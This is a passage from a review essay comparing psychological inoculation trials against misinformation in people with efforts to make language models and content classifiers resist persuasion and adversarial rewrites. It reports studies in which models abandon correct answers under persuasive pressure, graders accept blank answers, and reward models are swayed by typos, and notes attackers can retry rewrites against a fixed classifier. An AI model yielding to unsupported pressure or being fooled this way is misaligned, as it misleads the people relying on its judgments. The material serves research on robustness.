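Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8-billion-parameter Llama would change its answer, using only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to its partner's. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference, so the model had apparently learned to choose the more plausible answer. This should work well for trivia the model has partly learned, but it would help much less with a surprising truth or a plausible lie about last week's events, which are both common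 in fact-checking.

A later study, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), uses longer persuasion and harder questions. It introduced DuET-PD, a test of 2,246 multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and safety. The model answers each question and then receives three messages, which argue for a wrong answer if it was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. A separate check records its answer after each message, as in Huang and colleagues' study.

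On the knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99% of the corrections but also abandoned 97% of its right answers. GPT-4o accepted 85% and abandoned 51%. If accepted corrections count as hits and abandoned right answers as false alarms, d′ is about 0.4 for Llama and 1.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was therefore less open to correction but better at telling corrections from misinformation. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different questions.

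Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferred responses to both misleading and corrective persuasion. Its accuracy on safety questions after misleading messages rose from 4% to 77%. They report that this balanced training improved both resistance and openness to correction, while training only to resist, or instructing the model to weigh evidence carefully, did not improve both. They held out half the questions for testing but used the same persuasion techniques in both halves, so the result does not show whether the model would remain balanced when it meets an unfamiliar technique.

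The balance between accepting corrections and keeping right answers did not hold up well in medicine. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports a test on 800 clinical questions that challenged wrong answers with valid clinical evidence and right answers with pressure but no evidence. The DuET-PD method accepted 98% of the corrections but scored only 36% on a measure that also required keeping right answers, so it must often have yielded to unsupported pressure. Models trained for firmness could instead become harder to correct. The test is useful for classifiers because a model could pass it by checking whether a message contains any evidence, even when it can't tell from memory which answer is more plausible.

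## Trials of inoculation in people

Much of the appeal of inoculating a classifier comes from trials in people, which began with an experiment McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961. Students read essays about cultural truisms, which are beliefs that almost nobody questions. For some truisms, they read arguments against the belief, followed by refutations. For others, they read only supporting arguments, or no essay at all. A few days later, they read a strong attack on each belief. The attacks weakened belief least where students had first read counterarguments and their refutations, but McGuire and Papageorgis reported too few statistics to allow an exact calculation of the effect size.

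Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities. They used McGuire's original material on antibiotics and wrote new essays on the importance of investing in education. Each student rated both beliefs on a 15-point scale after reading the essays, then again after an attack two to seven days later.

| Essays read first | Belief before attack | Belief after attack | Fall |
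|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted counterarguments | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The inoculated students' beliefs fell least, as the theory predicts. They fell one point less than the beliefs of students who read supporting arguments, but nearly half of that difference comes from the inoculated students' lower starting point. After the attack, the inoculated group was only 0.5 to 0.6 points above the other two groups. On the topic of antibiotics alone, inoculated students did not resist significantly better than students who had read nothing. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the sixty-year-old essays may have lost some credibility. In their pilot test, none of McGuire's original beliefs still scored high enough to count as a truism.

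*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961), a follow-up with 168 students, tested whether refuting some arguments against a belief also protects it against others. Belief in four health truisms averaged 12.44 out of 15 without an attack and 9.94 after one. Students who had already read a refutation of the arguments used in the attack averaged 12.16. When the attack used new arguments, the average was 9.96, so the refutation gave practically no protection. Adding an essay of supporting arguments raised the average after an attack with new arguments to about 11.2, although supporting arguments alone had no significant effect. McGuire notes that other experiments had found some protection against new arguments, but less than against refuted ones.

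Banas and Rains combined the results of many later experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. The effect sizes that Fransen and colleagues report from it convert to a Cohen's d of about 0.43 for inoculation compared with no treatment and 0.22 compared with supporting arguments. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and is not the d′ of signal detection theory. A d of 0.43 means that a randomly chosen inoculated person resists better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 62% of the time. The meta-analysis included none of McGuire's experiments, because he had reported too few statistics. Only about half of the included experiments compared inoculation with supporting arguments, the comparison that matters most for his theory.

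### Videos about manipulation techniques

Newer trials mostly teach people to recognise manipulative techniques. Fransen and colleagues object that this leaves out a crucial part of McGuire's method, which strengthens a belief the person already holds. Someone may recognise that a message is manipulative and still be influenced by it.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds each, including the one on false dichotomies with the *Star Wars* scene. Across six laboratory experiments, 6,464 participants in the United States each watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative and a neutral version on the same subject, and participants saw one of the two, chosen at random.

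The researchers measured discernment as the difference between a person's average ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The table gives each video's effect on discernment as Cohen's d.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
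| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

This is good evidence that people can learn from a very short lesson to recognise a technique, even in subjects the lesson never mentioned. The effects on trust and sharing were smaller, in most cases about half as large or less. They may also depend on the test, because every participant had to judge whether each post was manipulative. In the repeat experiment, the researchers varied the order of the questions and found no significant difference, but even people who answered the sharing question first had seen the manipulation question by the time they reached the second post.

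Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of them a headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. The trial collected 11,432 answers from viewers, about 4% of those asked, and 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

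Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often on average. Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. It was 0.13 for false dichotomies and 0.05 for emotional language. All six headlines contained a technique, so the trial could not show whether viewers also became more likely to see techniques where there were none. One of the emotional headlines was for a heartwarming story about an airline, which readers can correctly call emotional without thinking it manipulative.

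### The Instagram trial

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a 19-second video. In February 2025, Instagram showed the video as an advertisement to 375,597 UK users aged 18 to 34. It warned them about emotional manipulation and gave an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as an example.

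The researchers sent their test question only to the 45,285 people who had watched at least half the video. Of these, 403 answered, or about one in 930 of the people Instagram had shown the video to. The question gave an invented headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. In the treated group, 60% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38% of 403 people in a control group. Cohen's h was 0.43, more than eight times the effect of the longer YouTube video about emotional language.

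The way people entered the two groups could explain much of this difference. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow random assignment, so the researchers assigned people by birth month, with those born in April, July or October in the control group. That should make the groups similar at the start. But the treated group then lost the 88% of users who had not watched half the video, while the control group had no such filter. People who keep watching an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at recognising manipulation, or may pay more attention to advertisements.

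The response rates suggest the same, at 0.9% in the treated group and 0.3% in the control group. Treated users were also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more, which the researchers interpret as a change in behaviour. However, clicks per completed answer were similar in the two groups, at 0.36 and 0.32, so the extra clicks may just reflect a more responsive audience.

The question itself is also a problem. The control group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so something drew them towards the wrong answer. Perhaps people who doubted the headline chose the option containing the word "false". Treated users had seen an example of fearmongering one to ten days earlier, which could have made fearmongering a more attractive answer regardless of the headline.

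When the researchers asked again five months later, 66% of 244 treated respondents and 44% of 432 control respondents were correct, almost the same gap as before. The researchers don't know whether any of these people had answered the first time. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short message about one technique is easy to remember. But a difference between the treated and control audiences would also last for months, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the video.

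The researchers acknowledge that viewers selected themselves, and they chose to test only those who had seen enough of the video for it to work. Comparing everyone offered the video with everyone not offered it would have been fairer but would have required many more answers. If the video did nothing for those who stopped watching early, the average gain across all the users shown it would have been less than three points, even if the video caused the whole 21-point difference.

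### How long the effects last

Controlled experiments show more fading. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. One used a text about climate change, one used the Bad News game, and three used videos about emotional language. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days. The table shows the effect size (Cohen's d) relative to an untreated group for the text, the game and the last video experiment.

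| Intervention | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text experiment is the closest of the five to McGuire's original method. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. Reading a misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had first read the inoculation message, the average rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition. Resistance to the petition would only have kept the estimate from falling, so it probably rose because the message also told people about the scientific consensus. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the warning and refutation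 from the benefit of learning about the consensus.

Reading the text a second time helped people remember it but did not significantly improve their estimates. The booster for the game, a five-minute version with a new scenario, also improved memory but did not significantly affect the ratings at 29 days. That experiment ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it could easily have missed a small lasting benefit.

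The last video experiment compared three boosters: the original video again, a second explanation of the technique without the warning, and only a warning with emotional music. At 29 days, the explanation produced the largest effect (0.44). The repeated video and the warning produced effects of 0.25 and 0.26, barely more than the 0.23 for people who received no booster. The warning was designed to increase people's motivation to resist manipulation but did not significantly do so.

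Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory matters more than motivation for lasting protection. People who remembered the lesson resisted misinformation better, but this doesn't prove that memory was the cause, because attentive people may both remember more and judge posts more carefully. The booster results are better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the videos. The researchers say the memory explanation performed best, but they don't report testing whether it beat the others.

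The video's effect may also have lasted partly because everyone in that experiment took the test immediately after watching. The researchers compare this experiment with an earlier one that tested different people at each time, and note that taking a test can itself act as a booster. People who see the video as an advertisement don't take a test. The researchers also write that video effects without a booster lost significance within two weeks. This doesn't fit the result at 29 days, but it may refer to the earlier experiment. Many participants also dropped out (60% in the last video experiment), and those who stayed may have been more interested in the subject.

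Maertens and colleagues found that the text's effect lasted longer than the game's, but the two covered different subjects and were assessed with different tests. They also cite a 2023 meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, in which protection against particular content was stronger than protection against techniques. A narrower lesson may be easier to remember and apply, but someone has to know which falsehood to prepare people for.

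### Discernment or suspicion

The game experiment measured success by how unreliable people found misleading posts, so becoming more suspicious of all posts would also have raised their scores. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier trials with signal detection methods and argued that some interventions make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. Seabrooke and colleagues later failed to reproduce the improvement from Bad News, which is consistent with that argument.

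Including neutral posts, as the video experiments did, makes the test much better but not conclusive. Researchers usually subtract one average rating from the other, and a change in the response criterion can alter that difference. Suppose a person labels 2% of neutral posts and 16% of manipulative posts as manipulative, a gap of 14 points. If the person becomes more suspicious, the rates might rise to 31% and 69%, a gap of 38 points. The gap has almost tripled, but d′ is about 1 in both cases. This distortion is greatest when people initially label very few posts as manipulative, or nearly all of them.

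A later meta-analysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) used signal detection theory directly. Van der Linden and colleagues cite it as evidence that inoculation helps people identify manipulation without making them unduly sceptical of credible content. This answers the objection that the wrong statistic produced the benefit. Van der Linden is an author of both papers, which is no reason to dismiss the result, though an independent analysis would be useful. The meta-analysis also uses the test items of the trials it combines, and if the honest items were unusually easy to recognise, a better statistic can't correct for that.

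The two sides may also be measuring different abilities. A person can get better at separating manipulative posts from neutral ones without getting better at separating false claims from true ones, because true claims can be emotional and false ones can be dry. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell true from false. It combined inoculation with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether something is true. The two together improved people's ability to tell true from false, but neither did so alone. The paper's co-authors included Stephan Lewandowsky and Beth Goldberg, who had worked on the YouTube trial, so the result did not come from opponents of inoculation.

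A plausible explanation is that the lesson teaches people what to notice and the prompt gives them a reason to use it when judging truth. A campaign that uses only the video will probably help people recognize a technique, but there is much less reason to expect that they will believe fewer falsehoods.

Learning to recognise manipulation may not change what people do on social media. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people in the United Kingdom real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with these posts more than labels marking posts as false did. Engagement is closer to ordinary behaviour than answers on a rating scale are, but it would also fall if people became warier of posts in general.

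*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The study tested whether lessons on emotional language and emotional manipulation led people to notice these techniques unprompted and disengage from posts that used them. The lessons had limited effects. Emotional posts are common on social media and attract attention, and people scrolling past them are not asked whether they are manipulative.

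## Where trained classifiers and human minds differ

A content classifier has to label every text, whereas people scrolling through a feed often don't judge what they see. People can therefore learn a lesson about manipulation and never use it, but a classifier can't fail this way. Whether the rest of inoculation theory applies to classifiers depends on how exposure produces resistance, and a classifier changes very differently from a person.

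### The case for the analogy

Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko proposed inoculation prompting for medical chatbots in *Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation* (2026), a comment on Omar and colleagues' study of medical falsehoods. According to HealthExec, they expect that a model trained to produce false health claims will answer truthfully, or challenge such claims, once it is instructed to be helpful instead. The closest human parallel is probably the Bad News game, whose players learn manipulation tactics by using them.

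Raza and colleagues note that developers usually treat falsehoods in training data as contamination and filter them out. A model trained on the filtered data hasn't learned to reject those falsehoods. McGuire had the same worry about people who hold truisms, because they have had no practice defending them. Raza and colleagues add that false claims share patterns of language, such as a question that assumes a cover-up or a sentence that implies a cause from timing alone. Filtering out particular claims leaves those patterns in the rest of the data. A model that sees many labelled falsehoods might learn to recognise the patterns, much as viewers of a short video learn to recognise a false dichotomy.

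Both arguments are reasonable, and models trained on labelled falsehoods rejected more new ones. But van der Linden and Kyrychenko offered a proposal rather than results, and Raza and colleagues call theirs primarily conceptual. More importantly, people have trained classifiers on labelled examples for decades without using psychology. The comparison with inoculation is useful only if it predicts something that ordinary training doesn't, for example that a warning helps, that refutations matter, or that a weak example works better than a strong one.

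### Threat

A person who realises that a belief is vulnerable has a reason to prepare a defence. A classifier in training has no such reason. After each batch of examples, its parameters change by a fixed rule:

new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of L at old θ)

As before, θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A warning can affect this calculation only as extra text in the input. If the developer puts the same warning before every training text, it carries no information about the label, and the classifier can learn to ignore it. If the developer puts it only before manipulative texts, the classifier can learn that the warning means "manipulative", which won't help when attackers leave the warning out.

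There is no evidence on this point. Raza, Huang, Kanaan and their colleagues all trained models on falsehoods, but none reports training one group of models with warnings and another without.

A warning in a prompt works differently, because a language model's answer depends on everything in the prompt. The model has learned from human writing, where sceptical text often follows a warning about fraud. The warning could therefore make a sceptical answer more probable without anything resembling alarm. This mechanism is only a guess, but some of the ratings that Kanaan and colleagues collected fit it. Their forewarning lowered Gemma-2-27B's credibility ratings of generated narratives by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, while an unrelated message with no warning in it lowered them by 0.19.

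The two messages affected Gemma's ratings of genuine items differently. The unrelated message lowered them by 0.30 points, which made the model worse at separating genuine from suspect items, whereas the forewarning made it better. The content of a warning can therefore matter. But lower ratings do not show that a model has responded to a threat, and a researcher who measured only the ratings of suspect texts would have found the two messages equally effective.

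This difference between people and classifiers may not matter much, because psychologists are no longer sure how much threat contributes to people's resistance. If people resist mainly because they remember the lesson, as Maertens and colleagues concluded, a classifier's lack of motives is only a small disadvantage.

### Refutation and surface cues

People who read a weak argument and its refutation may then think of their own counterarguments, which would help explain why inoculation sometimes protects them against arguments they haven't seen. A classifier only has to reproduce the labels, so training reinforces any feature of the text that helps predict them, even if a person wouldn't accept it as a reason for the label.

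In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave photographs from CIFAR-10 new labels at random, so that a photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat". They then altered its pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, though a person would still have seen a dog. They trained a new network only on these altered images and their new labels, most of which would look plainly wrong to a person.

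The new network classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the researchers gave every dog the same wrong label, every ship another wrong label, and so on, so the visible shapes consistently matched the wrong labels. The network still scored 44%. It must have learned from faint pixel patterns that people don't notice but that predict the category in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because they are useful on ordinary images but easy for an attacker to reverse. When an adversarial image fools a network, the network may be using evidence that is reliable in ordinary data but that the attacker has faked.

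Later work limits this explanation. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that carried no reusable pattern of this kind, so some errors are specific to one network. Li, Wang and colleagues report in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that non-robust features lose most of their value when networks learn by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The features may therefore be shortcuts specific to learning from labels. Content classifiers usually learn from labels, so they may still rely on these shortcuts.

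The evidence for persuasive text is indirect. A classifier can rely on word choices and sentence lengths that a person would never cite as reasons for a label. ESIM, for example, learned that "more than" and "less than" usually went with a particular label. Phrases that the language model overused when writing the training rewrites could mislead a classifier in the same way.

A language model can write a refutation, and Huang and colleagues trained theirs to do so. But even if the refutation is sound, it may not have produced the verdict. Modzelewski and colleagues got mixed results with correct and incorrect analyses of intent, which only weakly support the idea that a model's analysis guides its answer.

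In this kind of training, labels serve most of the purpose that McGuire assigned to refutations, but they have more control over what a classifier learns than refutations have over what a person believes. A person who reads a weak argument without a refutation may still argue back, whereas training on a false claim labeled "true" moves a classifier towards "true", however feeble the claim is. Raza and colleagues warn that without clear labels "immunization becomes poison", because the model would learn the false claims as knowledge.

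### Dose

An attack that leaves people unconvinced is the right dose for inoculating them, but an example that leaves a classifier's verdict unshaken is often a poor lesson. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, the size of the push that one example gives to the classifier's score is:

push = 1 − p

where p is the probability the classifier already gives to the correct label. If a mild rewrite leaves p at 98%, the push is 0.02. If a strong rewrite lowers p to 2%, the push is 0.98, or 49 times as large. By this measure, the most instructive examples are the ones that do convince the classifier.

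However, the effects of mild examples can add up, since a classifier may see thousands of them. In the simple linear model, mild rhetoric with balanced labels was enough to protect against rhetoric of any strength. Only an experiment can settle how often this happens with real text. The evidence so far is indirect, mainly from altered images and from experiments in which Tamber and colleagues shifted their models' internal numbers, and on the whole it favours stronger examples.

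An overdose also means something different for a person than for a classifier. A strong argument may persuade a person before the refutation arrives. A strong example with the correct label can't mislead a classifier in this way, because the label determines the direction in which training changes the classifier. The danger is instead that the training data contains too many falsehoods. Raza and colleagues fear that too large a share of them could teach a chatbot to generate misinformation instead of rejecting it. A classifier can't generate misinformation, but it could become too ready to answer "false".

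Van der Linden and Kyrychenko's proposal doesn't use a weak dose at all. It relies on inoculation prompting, for which Wichers and colleagues offer a mathematical sketch. They assume that training continues until the model fits the training signal as closely as possible. In simplified form, the amount of an unwanted trait that the model has to learn is then:

trait left to learn = T* − T(s)

T* is the level of the trait that the training signal rewards, and T(s) is the level the original model already shows under the instruction s. Suppose T* is 95%, so that a model that fits the data best gives misinformation in 95% of answers. If the instruction alone makes the model do so in 90% of answers, training has to add only five percentage points. If the model mostly refuses and gives misinformation in only 10% of answers, training has to add 85 points, and more of that change may carry over into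 ordinary use. A good instruction therefore draws out the trait strongly before training. Wichers and colleagues point out that developers can check this without training anything.

A cautious medical chatbot may fail that check. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out unwanted behaviour such as bad medical advice, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers had to try ten rewordings of one prompt to find a stronger version. If Wichers and colleagues' sketch is right, a chatbot that refuses to produce misinformation on request would absorb more of it from the training that van der Linden and Kyrychenko recommend, unless the developer first found an instruction the chatbot would follow.

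The sketch gives no reason to expect the model to get better at recognising misinformation, though it still might. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that inoculated models had still learned the unwanted behaviour and would show it again under some instructions. A model that has learned to produce misinformation may well have learned what it looks like.

### Time

Protection fades in people, and van der Linden (2023) recommends booster shots and feedback in the *Foolproof* extract. A trained classifier's parameters don't change with time, so it will give the same text the same score a year later, apart from any randomness the developer has built in. No experiment is needed to establish this advantage over people.

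The protection can still disappear if the developer later trains the classifier for another purpose, though the evidence for this is indirect. Further training made Kanaan and colleagues' control models less cautious, but those models had no defensive training to lose. Cai, Du and colleagues' image networks did lose a defence, but only while training on stronger attacks.

A classifier's protection also weakens over time because the world changes. If the library in the earlier example starts opening on Sundays, a classifier that has memorised that claim as false will reject an accurate notice. Attackers change too, and can keep trying new styles against a classifier that has stayed the same since its release.

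For these reasons, a person may only need a booster that reminds them of the original lesson, but a classifier needs one with examples of whatever is new, probably mixed with some old ones so that the update doesn't erase what it learned before. Raza and colleagues ask whether small updates of this kind would be enough or whether each would require repeating the full fine-tuning, but they don't yet have an answer.

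### Population

People vary in how they respond to inoculation. Van der Linden writes that Google found substantial cultural differences in the effects of its campaigns in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. He also hopes for "psychological herd immunity", in which enough people resist misinformation to stop its spread. In a sense, this depends on people responding differently, because a false story that convinces one person may reach a friend who sees through it and doesn't pass it on.

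Copies of one classifier all make the same errors, so a majority vote among them doesn't help as it can among human moderators. Suppose a rewrite has a 20% chance of fooling any one moderator, and five moderators judge it independently and decide by majority vote. The rewrite gets through only if it fools at least three of them, which happens about 6% of the time. With five copies of a classifier that errs on 20% of rewrites, 20% still get through. Real moderators don't err independently either, because they read the same news and follow the same guidelines, but their errors are rarely identical.

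An attacker can also try hundreds of versions of the same false claim on a classifier. A person would notice the repetition by the third or fourth version, but a classifier with fixed parameters judges the 200th as if it were the first. Once a version succeeds, it will succeed against every copy of the classifier that receives the same input. A platform can limit the number of attempts or watch for near-copies, but these protections are separate from the classifier.

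None of this requires an experiment, since classifiers with identical parameters make identical errors. It is less clear how far different classifiers share weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned most from non-robust features were also the easiest to fool with adversarial images made for another network, as expected if the networks had learned the same patterns. Zhao and colleagues found that several models from different developers, used as graders, accepted the same contentless answers. The extent of this overlap is unknown for persuasive rewrites.

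Copying also greatly helps the defender, because a developer who has trained a better classifier can replace every copy at once, whereas a public campaign has to reach people one at a time and many of them skip the video. Developers could also create some variety by running classifiers from separate training runs side by side. Kanaan and colleagues' runs of the same recipe differed considerably in how well they protected Llama. This makes relying on a single run risky, but it also suggests that separate runs may not all fail on the same texts.

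### Susceptibility

Psychologists' catalogues of persuasion techniques would be a good guide to what a classifier needs to resist if classifiers fell for the same tricks as people. Huang and colleagues tested several tactics that research on people had linked to persuasion, comparing each with the same false arguments without the tactic. Across the 18 combinations of model and subject, the models kept an average of 33% of their right answers when given the false arguments alone.

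Attributing the message to an authority left that average unchanged, but only because the models shifted in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini, the larger Llama and both Qwen models became easier to persuade on all three subjects. Mistral 7B became much harder to persuade, keeping 41% of its right answers instead of 20%. The smallest model was persuaded almost every time with or without the attribution.

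Huang and colleagues cite studies in which politeness reduced people's resistance, but polite versions of the arguments made the models more resistant in 13 of the 18 combinations and raised average resistance to 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 38%. Both results need some caution because GPT-4o wrote the polite and statistical versions by paraphrasing the originals, and Huang and colleagues did not include a neutral paraphrase. The human annotator who checked a sample found that some of the added statistics contradicted each other, so the rewriting may have made the arguments worse.

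GPT-4o-mini was also much easier to persuade after an instruction that described it as having low self-esteem, keeping 53% of its right answers instead of 72%. In the human research that Huang and colleagues cite, people with moderate self-esteem are easier to persuade than those with low or high self-esteem. But the instruction doesn't give the model any self-esteem, and the researchers say they are not trying to reproduce human states of mind. The model may be playing the part of someone who gives in.

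The medical results are also mixed. People often defer to authority, and HealthManagement's summary reports that appeals to authority made models accept more falsehoods too, including in the short cases written by doctors. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* instead gives a senior clinician's endorsement as an example of a frame that made models more sceptical. The summary is probably the better guide because it reports the effect of each fallacy separately. Mahmud Omar, who co-led the study, told Live Science that models fail differently from doctors. An unsure doctor hedges or orders another test, whereas a model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Specialised medical training didn't help the models, though one would expect it to help a doctor.

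Other failures have no human counterpart. Zhao and colleagues' graders sometimes accepted blank or nearly blank answers as correct. Tamber and colleagues could make a reward model prefer a rejected answer by adding typos and shuffling its words. Researchers working from a catalogue of rhetoric would not have thought to test either of these, so a defence that covered every technique in the psychology textbooks could still leave a classifier open to attacks that would not fool a person.

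Unlike classifiers, people have weaknesses such as fatigue and a wish to see their own side proved right. However, a classifier's training data may favour one side.

Most of this evidence is indirect, because the human and model results come from separate experiments with different messages. In one small direct comparison, Kanaan and colleagues asked people to rate the trustworthiness of narratives that their grader had accepted or rejected. The accepted narratives scored only 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale, so the grader's decisions matched human judgments of believability only slightly.

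### What carries over, and how to test the rest

General suspicion is a risk for both people and classifiers, whatever the mechanism. Raza and colleagues worry, for example, that a model trained on many false claims about vaccines might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

Classifiers, like people, need to be tested on new techniques, and the need is probably greater for classifiers. A person who has understood why one false dichotomy is wrong will usually recognise another in different words, but a classifier may have learned only the wording. Raza and colleagues recommend testing models on kinds of falsehood that were missing from training and on false claims that emerged after training, and psychologists could adopt both tests.

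The disputed parts of the analogy need their own experiments. Each experiment below would use both honest and manipulative persuasive texts, and would measure discrimination between them and the share of attacks that succeed.

| Link | Experiment | Result that would support the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Put a warning, a neutral sentence of equal length, or nothing before the same refuted examples, in prompts and in training | Discrimination improves most with the warning, including on later texts that come without one |
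| Refutation | Train language models on the same labelled falsehoods with matching corrections, corrections taken from other claims, or none | Matching corrections give the best protection against new arguments |
| Dose | Train copies of a classifier on mild, moderate or strong rewrites of the same claims, then attack all of them with new strong rewrites | Mild rewrites protect at least as well as strong ones |
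| Time | Train a protected classifier on unrelated work, retest it, then give it a few of the original examples | Protection declines with further training, and a small booster restores it |
| Population | Find rewrites that fool one classifier, then try them on separate training runs, on other developers' classifiers and on people | Errors vary between classifiers about as much as between people |
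| Susceptibility | Give people and classifiers the same rewrites and the same evidence | The techniques that mislead people most also mislead classifiers most |

The test of refutation would be among the easiest to run, because Raza and colleagues have already paired each false claim with a correction. Researchers would only have to shuffle the corrections and retrain the model. The retrained model should fail badly if training works through the reasons in the corrections. If the model learns mainly from the labels, shuffled corrections should work almost as well, at least when it only has to accept or reject a claim.
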